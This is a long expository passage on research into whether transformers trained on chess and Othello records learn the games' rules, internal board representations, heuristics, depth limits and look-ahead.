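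### Unfamiliar starting positions

Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 arrangements, which makes memorized openings much less useful. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) uses the variant to test a transformer with 270 million parameters. The model's training data was about 528 million positions from ordinary games, each labeled with the move Stockfish rated best.

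This network receives a description of the current board rather than a list of moves, so the experiment tests whether it can apply the rules to a strange position, but not whether it can keep track of the position. Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. They could then test the network on such positions.

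| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions from new games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks against a lone black king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The Chess960 starting positions are an easy test, because the pawns stand on their usual squares and a program that always advanced the king's pawn two squares would make a legal move every time. Complete games are a better test, because the unusual arrangement affects play for many moves. In those, 99.36 percent of the network's moves were legal, compared with 99.92 percent in standard chess. The last row is also informative, since nothing like fifteen knights occurs in an ordinary game. The network seems to have learned how a knight moves regardless of how many are on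 the board, but it could not use the extra knights effectively.

The network's playing strength carried over to Chess960 less well than its ability to make legal moves. In a tournament with five weak settings of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960. Its Lichess ratings against people and programs were almost the same in the two games, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the network didn't fall behind on Lichess because human players also depend on memorized openings and get worse without them, while Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both games. The two ratings come from different pools of opponents, so they can't show that the network played equally well in both games.

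Karvonen's chess network also played worse after random openings, but his edits restored much of its strength. Nobody has shown the same for Chess960, where the network may not have learned which plans suit the new arrangement.

One difficult rule can also cause more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested general-purpose models on boards with randomly placed pieces. The player to move was in check in 54 percent of these positions, compared with 0.4 percent of the familiar ones, and a player in check must deal with the threat to the king. Positions with a check accounted for 57 to 97 percent of each model's illegal moves on the random boards, so much of the models' apparent trouble with unfamiliar positions was a failure to notice or answer a check. The network of Mészáros and colleagues had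 a related weakness. On puzzles with unfamiliar material, its only illegal moves came from moving a piece that was shielding its own king, which happened in 4 of the 342 positions with such a piece.

### How long can a fixed number of layers keep track?

A transformer's fixed number of layers may also impose a limit that varied training can't remove. Each move changes the board left by the one before, but a transformer processes the whole list of moves in parallel. Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, whereas a recurrent network can make one update per move, however long the game lasts.

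*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains the limit with a simple puzzle. Five balls stand in a row, and the task is to work out where ball 5 ends up after a long list of swaps, such as "swap balls 1 and 3". Earlier work had shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that many simple units can solve together in a fixed number of parallel steps. The puzzle is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If the two classes differ, as most researchers believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the puzzle for lists of every length.

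The same limit applies to chess, because chess moves can carry out the swaps. Merrill and colleagues put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, Black makes these moves while White shuffles a piece between a1 and b1:

a8a7, c8c6, a7c7, c6a6, c7c8, a6a8

A game can contain any number of these exchanges in a row. Anyone who can always tell whether the rook has returned to a8 can also solve the five-ball puzzle, so tracking chess must be at least as hard as solving that puzzle.

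The proof assumes a game record that names only squares. Standard notation also marks every rook move with an R, and the last such move gives the rook's square. Merrill and colleagues therefore say standard notation may make the task easier, so the limit applies less clearly to Karvonen's networks than to those of Toshniwal and colleagues or Walker and Lyons.

Transformers can get around part of the problem by not following the moves in order. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, give the example of a light switch that is flipped many times. A person might follow every flip to find out whether the light ends up on, but a transformer can count the flips in a single layer and check whether the total is odd.

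For problems that counting can't solve, Liu and colleagues describe a more general shortcut. It treats each move as a rule that maps every possible state to the next one. It then combines neighboring rules in pairs, so that eight rules become four, then two, then one. The final rule gives the combined result of all eight moves, and reaching it takes three rounds instead of eight. A list of length $T$ needs about $\log_2 T$ rounds, so the number of layers still grows with the length, but slowly.

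The theorem shows that shortcuts exist in principle, but it doesn't provide a practical one for chess. The width of the network in this construction grows with the number of possible states, and chess has far too many positions for that. A real network would have to exploit the structure of the game, for instance by tracking each square or piece separately.

Shortcuts can also be fragile. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on lists in which each entry had an even chance of flipping the switch. The networks did very well on new lists of that kind, but their accuracy fell when flips were much rarer or more common, or when the lists were longer. Liu and colleagues suspected that the networks were counting flips and had trouble with totals that were rare in training. Recurrent networks stayed perfectly accurate. A method can therefore give the right answer on familiar data and fail elsewhere,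 but this doesn't show that the championship version of Othello-GPT fails for the same reason.

The limit is about lists of unlimited length, while real games end. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, work out how many layers are enough for a list of a given length. For any problem with a fixed, finite set of states, a transformer can track a list of length $n$ with

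$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 60-move game of Othello would need 29 layers by this formula, and doubling the length would add only four more. With 32 layers, the formula covers lists of up to 64 moves. (The paper's introduction says 107, apparently because it leaves out the rounding.) With 80 layers, it covers more than 250,000. As with the general shortcut, the formula ignores how wide the network would have to be for a game with as many positions as chess.

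Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on a close relative of the swapping puzzle. To follow $n$ steps, a transformer needed about $4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$ layers, so eight layers would be enough for roughly 31 steps, about half a game of Othello. An eight-layer network may still be able to track an Othello game beyond that point, because they chose the puzzle as one of the hardest kinds of tracking, and ordinary games don't consist of endless swaps between pieces.

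The results of Walker and Lyons partly fit the theory. With two layers, their transformer was exact on 74.4 percent of positions in human games, while the recurrent networks scored between 96.6 and 99.1 percent. With six layers the gap almost disappeared, but the networks were also wider. In the longest random games, the recurrent networks failed too. None of the four designs was ever exact between moves 500 and 520, so the transformer's failure there can't be due only to its fixed number of layers.

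Nor can depth explain the difference between the two versions of Othello-GPT, because both have the same number of layers.

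## Has the model learned the rules or a collection of shortcuts?

A programmer would write the flipping rule of Othello as a single routine that works for every square. It would check each of the eight directions for a run of opposing discs with a friendly disc behind it. Nobody has found such a general rule in Othello-GPT. When researchers examined the version trained on random games neuron by neuron, they found many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares and some of them wrong in certain positions. People now say that the network has learned a "bag of heuristics", and they disagree about whether this is evidence against the claim that it represents the board internally.

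### One neuron on row 4

Each of Othello-GPT's eight layers contains 2,048 neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives and outputs a number that stays close to zero unless the sum is high enough. The network multiplies a fixed list of 512 numbers by that output and adds the result to the activations passed to later layers. If the list points in the direction that a probe uses to detect "D4 is theirs", the neuron pushes the internal board toward that state whenever it is active.

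*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a neuron in the second layer that came to light in 2024. It follows this rule:

If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

The rule makes sense because a player often takes A4 to trap discs along row 4, which makes them "theirs" for the next player, and D4 is a central square, so it always holds a disc. But the neuron doesn't check the colors. Suppose Black has just played A4:

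| B4, C4 and D4 before the move | After the move | Squares the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|
| white, white, black | black, black, black | all three |
| white, black, white | black, black, white | B4 and C4 |
| white, white, white (E4 also white, F4 empty) | white, white, white | none |

In the last row, Black traps no discs along row 4, and A4 is legal only because Black traps discs along another line, such as the diagonal through B5. The neuron still marks three white discs as black.

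The network can check whether B4 is occupied without computing the board position, because a square outside the center is occupied exactly when it appears earlier in the record. A neuron in the first layer performs this check and suppresses the A4 neuron if nobody has played B4. The rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, so the network needs other neurons when a player takes A5 with discs on B5 and C5.

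### How narrow rules add up

Many neurons add to the same activations, so several rules can push the reading of one square in different directions, and the stronger total determines the result. In the early layers, the reading often switches between "mine" and "theirs" before it settles. When the A4 neuron is active by mistake, the network usually still gets the squares right, but only in later layers.

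Neurons in the later layers use this board to find legal moves. One might respond when F1 is empty, E2 holds an opposing disc and D3 a friendly one, which makes F1 legal along a diagonal. Each such pattern consists of an empty square, a straight run of one to six opposing discs, and a friendly disc at the end. There are 960 patterns across all eight directions and the 60 playable squares, an average of 16 per square. For about three quarters of the patterns, the 2024 analysis found a neuron in the fifth to seventh layers that recognized a group including that pattern almost without error.

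It's a little misleading to call these neurons heuristics, because a heuristic can be wrong, while a move that completes one of the 960 patterns is always legal. The complete list of patterns is the placement rule written out case by case for an 8×8 board, much as the multiplication table is multiplication written out for small numbers. The A4 neuron is a heuristic, and so are neurons that respond mainly to the move number. The move number is useful because nobody can take a corner in the first few moves and edge squares are more often legal late in the game.

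The network's design may also make shortcuts hard to avoid. A person following a game remembers the board after the last move and updates it. In Othello-GPT, the board is complete only around the middle layers, and a layer processing move 21 can use only what earlier layers computed for move 20. By the time the complete board for move 20 is available, most of the processing of move 21 is done. The network therefore has to combine incomplete boards, and a rule that is probably right is useful for that.

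Thousands of local checks could still come from a general rule. When an ordinary program computes legal moves, the processor also performs a long series of local checks, but a short piece of code generates them all. Nobody has found a short description that yields Othello-GPT's rules for every square, and the A4 neuron's failure to carry over to other squares suggests there may not be one.

### Describing neurons with decision trees

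*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automates the search with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is E2 theirs?", that leads to a prediction. For each neuron, the researchers used 6,000 games to train a tree that predicts the neuron's output from the board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. Each prediction takes at most four questions.

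In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in output for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A method that only added up the influence of single squares did worse, as expected if the neurons respond to combinations of squares. The other neurons in the layer may follow rules too long to express in four questions, or may work together in ways that a tree for a single neuron can't capture.

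The researchers then tested whether the network uses these neurons as the trees describe. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make it legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern and measured how far the probability of the move fell in positions with that pattern. As a control, they did the same in positions that had only the other pattern. These are the averages for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block:

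| Effect on the move's probability | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall, in percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The effect is specific but far from complete. In about two thirds of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without the neurons that supposedly detect it. Some of those moves may also have been legal along a third line, but the researchers conclude that their analysis misses other mechanisms.

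The paper also reports a test that replaced the well-described neurons with their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas replacing the same neurons with their average outputs caused a sharp drop in accuracy. The paper concludes that Othello-GPT performs "structured, rule-like reasoning" on an internal board, alongside less rule-like computation. Critics draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the bag of heuristics, although both sides are describing the same kind of neuron.

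### Does the network generalize by board?

Another way to find out what a network has learned is to teach it something new and see how it generalizes. A chess player who learns that a position is a draw will apply this to the same position however the players reached it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test called an inductive-bias probe. (It isn't a probe in the earlier sense, since nobody reads the activations.) For Othello it works like this:

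1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1. All move lists that lead to the same board share its label.
2. Train the network further on 100 labeled move lists.
3. Ask it to label move lists that it has not seen.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, and compare the answers for pairs of move lists.

If $\hat{m}(x)$ is the label that the network gives to the list $x$, the two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \text{same board}\big),$$

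$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \text{different boards}\big).$$

A network that generalizes by board should do well on both. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They compared networks that had already learned to predict Othello moves with networks that started from random parameters.

| Network | R-IB, random start | R-IB, trained on moves | D-IB, random start | D-IB, trained on moves |
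|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The top predictions of the networks trained on moves were legal more than 99 percent of the time, but all of these networks were worse at telling boards apart than networks with no Othello training. The four recurrent designs got better at treating the same board alike, while the transformer didn't improve on either score.

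The strong scores from a random start are also a reason to be careful with the test. It used only 210 ten-move openings, which play the same moves in different orders and end on the same board, and the shorter beginnings of those openings. A network might do fairly well on the beginnings just by tracking which squares have been played, without tracking who owns the discs.

Another experiment in the same paper had results more favorable to the networks. It trained them to answer fixed questions about the board, such as whether it has more black or white discs. The transformer that had already learned to predict moves answered this question correctly 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from scratch. Learning to predict moves had clearly taught it something useful about the board.

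If the networks don't generalize by board, they may generalize by legal moves. Many different positions allow the same next moves, as the chess openings with 2...e6 and 2...g6 did for White. The researchers computed D-IB separately for pairs of different boards that had the same legal moves and pairs that didn't. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first group and 0.625 on the second, so it was more likely to confuse boards that allow the same moves. The other four designs showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the boards often had some wrong squares but still had exactly the right legal moves.

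This result is compatible with the finding that linear probes can decode more than 99 percent of the board, because information can be present in the activations without being what the network most readily generalizes from. A linear probe learns from a large number of games which directions in the activations correspond to which squares. The inductive-bias probe gives the network only 100 examples and no hint that the board matters.

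### Why the network learns about discs it doesn't need yet

If training rewards the network only for predicting the next move, it's odd that the network should represent discs that have no effect on that move. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace how this happens. Suppose White is about to make move 20, and the color of the disc on B7 doesn't affect which moves are legal now but will at move 26. Training can still improve how the network represents B7 at move 20, because there are three ways in which a prediction error can change the calculation there:

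- **Direct learning.** An error in predicting move 20 changes the calculations that led to that prediction. This doesn't help with B7.
- **Pre-caching.** When the network predicts move 26, attention lets it use activations that it computed at move 20. An error at move 26 can therefore change those earlier calculations too, so that they store something useful for later.
- **Circuit sharing.** The network uses the same parameters at every point in the game. If it learns to work out the color of B7 because that matters at move 26, it will run the same calculation at move 20, whether or not the answer is useful there.

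The adjustment that training makes to the parameters is the sum of these parts:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}.$$

Rofin and colleagues first checked this on simple tasks in which they could block one part at a time. In one task, the network had to identify which token most often came after the token A. This required recording at each point whether the previous token was A, long before that information became useful. The networks couldn't learn the task when the researchers blocked pre-caching.

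They then trained a transformer on random Othello games twice, with the same starting parameters and the same order of games. The first run produced the finished network. During the second, they measured how much each part of every adjustment moved the network toward the finished network's representation of a square. The table shows 95 percent confidence intervals, and higher numbers mean more influence.

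| Source | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning has no measurable influence on how the model represents squares that don't affect the next move. These representations seem to come mostly from circuit sharing. Linear probes also read these squares less accurately than the others, and the gap widens in deeper layers. This explains why a network can represent nearly the whole board and still tend to group boards by their legal moves.

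It also fills a gap in Hinton's argument that good prediction requires understanding. Training can encourage a model to represent a fact about the board that doesn't help with the present move, as long as the fact helps often enough elsewhere in the game. In Othello, almost every disc meets that condition. In cumulative Connect-4 with very tall columns, the number of discs in a column hardly ever matters, so pre-caching and circuit sharing do little to encourage the model to represent it.

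Pre-caching means storing information that will be useful later, which is different from planning, or working out what will happen. Rofin and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, a language model from Google, the features most associated with pre-caching contributed less than others to predicting tokens several steps ahead.

### Two sets of rules in one network

If Othello-GPT has only learned shortcuts from records to next moves, a network that learns two games should need two sets of shortcuts. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of the same design on 40 million games, half from standard Othello and half from a variant:

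- In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip. If Black plays A4 with white discs on B4, C4 and D4 and a black disc on E4, the disc on C4 stays white.
- In DelFlank, players may place a disc next to any of their own, and trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. The starting position is also different.
- Iago has the same rules as standard Othello but scrambles the tokens, so that the token for one square stands for another.

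The networks predicted moves almost as well as possible in both of their games. In the mixed networks, Chawla and colleagues edited the internal board in one game using directions from probes trained on the other. This worked nearly as well as using probes trained on the game being edited. In the network trained on standard Othello and Iago, the two sets of directions looked almost unrelated, but after a single rotation their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for a random control. The researchers could also give the network a standard game, rotate its activations partway through, and get the correct predictions for Iago.

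So the networks used largely the same representation of the board for both games. This is hard to explain if each game has its own collection of shortcuts that don't represent the board. But it doesn't show that the networks update the board by general rules, since many neurons like the one on row 4 could still produce a shared representation.

The networks also needed to tell the games apart. A record in which nobody has trapped three discs in a line is legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip, so the best prediction is a weighted mixture of the predictions for each game. If both games are equally likely, and one allows ten moves and the other eight, a move that is legal in both should get a probability of $0.5/10 + 0.5/8$, or about 11 percent. A move that is legal only in the game with ten moves should get 5 percent.

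Chawla and colleagues traced this to a small part of the network. Neurons in the fourth layer respond to squares whose contents would differ between the two games, and attention in the fifth layer passes the information on. They tested this part on records that fit both games, counting only moves that are legal in one game but not the other. Before any steering, the moves legal in standard Othello received 48 percent of the probability. Steering the network toward standard Othello raised that share to 68 percent, and steering it toward NoMidFlip cut it to 1 percent. Steering a similar component of the fifth layer had no effect.

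The network trained on DelFlank behaved differently. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still fit the rules of standard Othello at move 10. When records did fit both sets of rules, the network treated them as standard Othello from early on, and probes could read the DelFlank board with 67 percent accuracy, compared with 99 percent for the standard board. As with the championship version of Othello-GPT, the difference came from the training data. Each network learned only two games, so the results don't show how a network would organize many rule sets.

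### Can the network's activations reveal a broken rule?

*From States to Dynamics* looks for the rules themselves in Othello-GPT's activations. It sorts illegal moves into three classes:

- The square is already occupied.
- The square is empty, but the move traps no discs for either player.
- The move would be legal if it were the other player's turn.

The researchers replaced one move in each legal game with an illegal one and trained linear probes on the network's activations at that point. On new games, one probe distinguished legal moves from illegal ones 89 percent of the time. Another classified moves as legal or as one of three kinds of violation, and was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The probes reached this accuracy even though the network had never seen an illegal move in training.

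The probes had the most trouble recognizing moves to occupied squares, which break the simplest rule. That would be strange if the network checked each move against a list of rules. The probes also show only what someone can read from the network, which may not be what the network uses. The network had just given each illegal move almost no probability, and some trace of the mismatch between its prediction and the move might be enough to separate legal from illegal moves. It would be harder to explain the three classes that way.

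The researchers also tried a method that needs no labeled examples. They measured how much the activations change from one turn to the next and found that the changes around an illegal move tend to have an unusual pattern. With this measure, a random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure rose to about 75 percent when they first separated the activations into simpler features, but the scores for legal and illegal moves still overlapped a great deal.

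Othello-GPT rarely makes illegal moves. The 7.1 percent probability of an illegal move by move 58 is cumulative, so the risk at any single move is much smaller. When the network played 1,000 games by sampling from its probabilities, 885 were legal from start to finish, and roughly one move in 500 was illegal. A short program that applied the rules would make no illegal moves. One would expect occasional errors like these from a network that used many approximate rules that usually, but not always, correct each other.

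### Can a bag of heuristics amount to competence?

Some researchers treat heuristics and world models as alternatives. Vafa and colleagues cite the bag of heuristics to support their conclusion that networks rely on heuristics rather than the state of the board when they learn new tasks. Part of the disagreement is about the term "world model". Chawla and colleagues use it for any internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state, in this case the board. By that definition, Othello-GPT has a world model, regardless of how it computes the board. If a world model must also contain the rules in a compact and general form, the evidence suggests that Othello-GPT doesn't have one.

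The philosopher Cameron Yetman asks a more basic question in *Representation in large language models* (2025), which is whether such networks use representations at all or only look up stored answers. He argues that an internal state of a system represents some feature if it meets four conditions:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the feature, meaning behavior that survives small changes in the circumstances.
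4. The state plays a causal role in producing that behavior.

The board representation in the version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games seems to meet all four of Yetman's conditions. Probes find the information, editing it changes the predicted moves as expected, and the model still follows the rules when someone replaces moves in the game. The version trained on championship games is a less clear case, because replacing a few moves is enough to make it break the rules. That doesn't prove that it has no representation of the board, since Yetman says only that the conditions are sufficient together, not that each is necessary.

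None of the four conditions concerns how the system produces the state, so a board assembled from hundreds of local rules can represent the position as well as one computed with a single general rule. The representation also doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Similarly, the networks that output wrong boards but the right legal moves can do as well as networks with accurate boards, as long as the only task is to predict the next move.

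But representing the board is a weaker achievement than understanding the game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree. It proposes that a system understands a property of a target if the system contains an adequate model of the target, the model tracks the property without memorizing it, stable links connect the model to the target, and the system can derive its predictions from the model. The scale runs from memorization to deriving a wide range of facts from a few principles.

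Freeborn measures the distance between them partly by compression. A hypothesis $H$ about some data $D$ captures a real pattern only if describing the hypothesis, and then whatever it leaves unexplained, takes less space than listing the data:

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D).$$

The 960 patterns for legal moves easily pass this test because they apply to every possible game of Othello. But they take far more space to write down than the one-sentence rule a person could derive them from.

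Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often end up in between, with what he calls fractured understanding. They learn real regularities, but their competence is spread over many fragments, each reliable in a limited area, and their internal variables often don't match the natural ones for the subject. Othello-GPT fits the first part of this description well but the second less well, since the content of each square can be read from a direction in its activations.

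A clearer example of fracture comes from the same paper as the inductive-bias probe. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and looked for the formula that best matched its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravity. A model that used the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time.

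People use shortcuts too. Freeborn counts a physicist's skill at catching a ball as understanding something about how balls move, even though the physicist doesn't solve Newton's equations to catch it. Strong chess players know that a rook is worth about five pawns and that it's usually wise to castle early. These rules fail in some positions, but we don't conclude that the players don't understand chess. It would be inconsistent to deny that a network is competent just because it uses rules of thumb.

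Still, when a rule of thumb fails, chess players can set it aside and work out what the pieces can do, just as a child who has memorized the multiplication table up to 12 can still multiply 13 by 12 on paper. As far as anyone has found, Othello-GPT can only use more rules of thumb. This hardly matters for legal moves on an 8×8 board, because the rules of thumb cover nearly every case and mostly correct each other's errors. It is fair to call the version trained on synthetic games competent at that task.

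Changing the rules would show whether a model has learned them or a collection of shortcuts. Someone who knows Othello could start playing NoMidFlip after hearing one sentence about it, and could play on a 10×10 board without further explanation. The networks in *MetaOthello* learned NoMidFlip from 20 million games, and a network with 60 move tokens has none for the extra squares of a larger board. This comparison is partly unfair, in the way Firestone warned about, because nobody can explain a new rule to a network that reads only moves.

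## Does a move predictor think ahead?

A network can work out which moves are legal from the current position alone, but whether a move is good depends on what happens afterwards. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

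One player might recognize the knight sacrifice at once, having seen many similar mates. Another might look ahead along one line, picturing the capture and then the rook on h4. A third might search, comparing this line with several others before choosing it. All three would play the same move, so we can't tell from a good move how the player found it.

The engine AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, search using a neural network that gives each move a probability and estimates who will win from each position. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains that the search can overturn the network's initial ranking of moves, for example when a highly ranked move turns out to allow a strong reply. Without a separate search, any look-ahead has to happen inside the network.

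### Recognition and calculation in human players

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters found better moves than the strong amateurs, but they didn't consider noticeably more moves or look much further ahead. De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory, which the grandmasters did almost without error.

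William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory test in 1973 with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After seeing a position for five seconds, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have learned thousands of familiar groups of pieces, and that these patterns also bring plausible moves to mind.

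Experts calculate too. De Groot's grandmasters worked through lines of play to check the moves that occurred to them. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) found that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise, though they studied a four-in-a-row game, not chess. Litman (2026) compares this finding with his own in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*.

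Attempts to predict human moves give mixed evidence about how much calculation matters. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a network that predicts what a person would play. Adding a search program improved its predictions for players rated 2300 and above, which suggests that experts' moves depend on calculation that the network alone doesn't reproduce. But *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a better predictor, Maia-3, that uses no search. Maia-3 predicts the person's move 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for Allie with search, and its lead grows with the players' rating. A network can evidently learn to predict many results of experts' calculation without a search program.

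Strong players with three minutes for a whole game rely heavily on recognition, and nobody concludes that they don't understand chess. So evidence that a network only recognizes patterns wouldn't show that it fails to reason in the thin sense, which requires only deriving a justified move from the position and the rules. Unlike such a network, though, the players can use extra time to check whether a familiar idea works.

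### A network trained on an engine's judgments

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, wanted to know how well a transformer can play chess without search if it learns from a program that searches. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, at 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one machine about 24 years.

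The transformers learned to predict these estimates from a description of the board and a proposed move. To play a game, a program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.

These networks therefore learn to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each move instead of the move the player made. The positions come from human games, but the networks' input is the current board instead of a list of moves. The network that Mészáros and colleagues tested on boards with up to fifteen knights was trained in a similar way.

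| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest network was also rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was 2299. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) uses the term "master" instead, because online ratings are much higher than those from games at a physical board and nobody has tested such networks in slow games.

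Memorized positions can't explain the results, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions occur in the training data. As with a tablebase, the search happened before the game began, but these networks can also evaluate positions that Stockfish never scored for them. The playing program compares every legal move but doesn't explicitly search the opponent's replies. The network might calculate those replies internally, since each layer could carry a calculation one step further. Among networks with the same number of parameters, one with two layers solved 54.7 percent of puzzles and one with 16 layers solved 81.3 percent. That fits the idea but doesn't establish it, because extra layers help with many things, and a four-layer network oddly did worse than the two-layer one.

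The network can fail to finish a winning game, which suggests that it isn't following a plan. Its training data scored every forced checkmate as 100 percent, so it can't reliably tell a mate in three moves from a mate in five. A person who has calculated a mate in three already knows the next move, but the network starts afresh each turn and may switch between winning lines until it draws or even loses. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were almost certain to win. The network also can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which would allow a draw, and it makes occasional tactical mistakes.

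### How a model can outplay everyone it learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained true move predictors, transformers with 50 million parameters, on Lichess game records. They trained them one character at a time, as Karvonen did. The records included each game's result, and the researchers excluded games with players above a set rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players.

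The improvement depends on how the program picks a move from the model's probabilities. If the model gives move $a$ a probability of $p(a)$, a program can sharpen the probabilities with a setting called the temperature, $\tau$:

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. Near 0, the program almost always plays the model's top prediction.

Here is an invented example. Three players each understand one kind of position perfectly and guess among ten legal moves in the other two kinds. If the three kinds are equally common, each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time. In any given position, the one who understands it always plays the best move and the others each play it a tenth of the time. A model that predicts the group perfectly therefore gives the best move a probability of

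$$\frac{1 + 0.1 + 0.1}{3} = 0.4,$$

and each of the nine other moves a probability of about 0.067.

| Temperature | Chance that the model plays the best move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the model plays no better than the best of the three players. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds in general if every player is equally likely to have supplied each move. The model's average result is then the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best player's. At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote. Players who know what to play in a position choose the same move, while the others' guesses are spread over many moves.

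Nobody in this example looks ahead, and the model doesn't have to either. The example also explains why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, which a vote can remove, but that a player rated 1500 is not just an error-prone version of one rated 2000. Voting can't supply an idea that the whole group lacks. The 1500 group's moves were also less varied in common positions, so the vote had less disagreement to resolve.

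The researchers measured the effect in 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was more than 5 points in some positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until one blunder. At the lower temperature, the model still chose Stockfish's top move only 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent.

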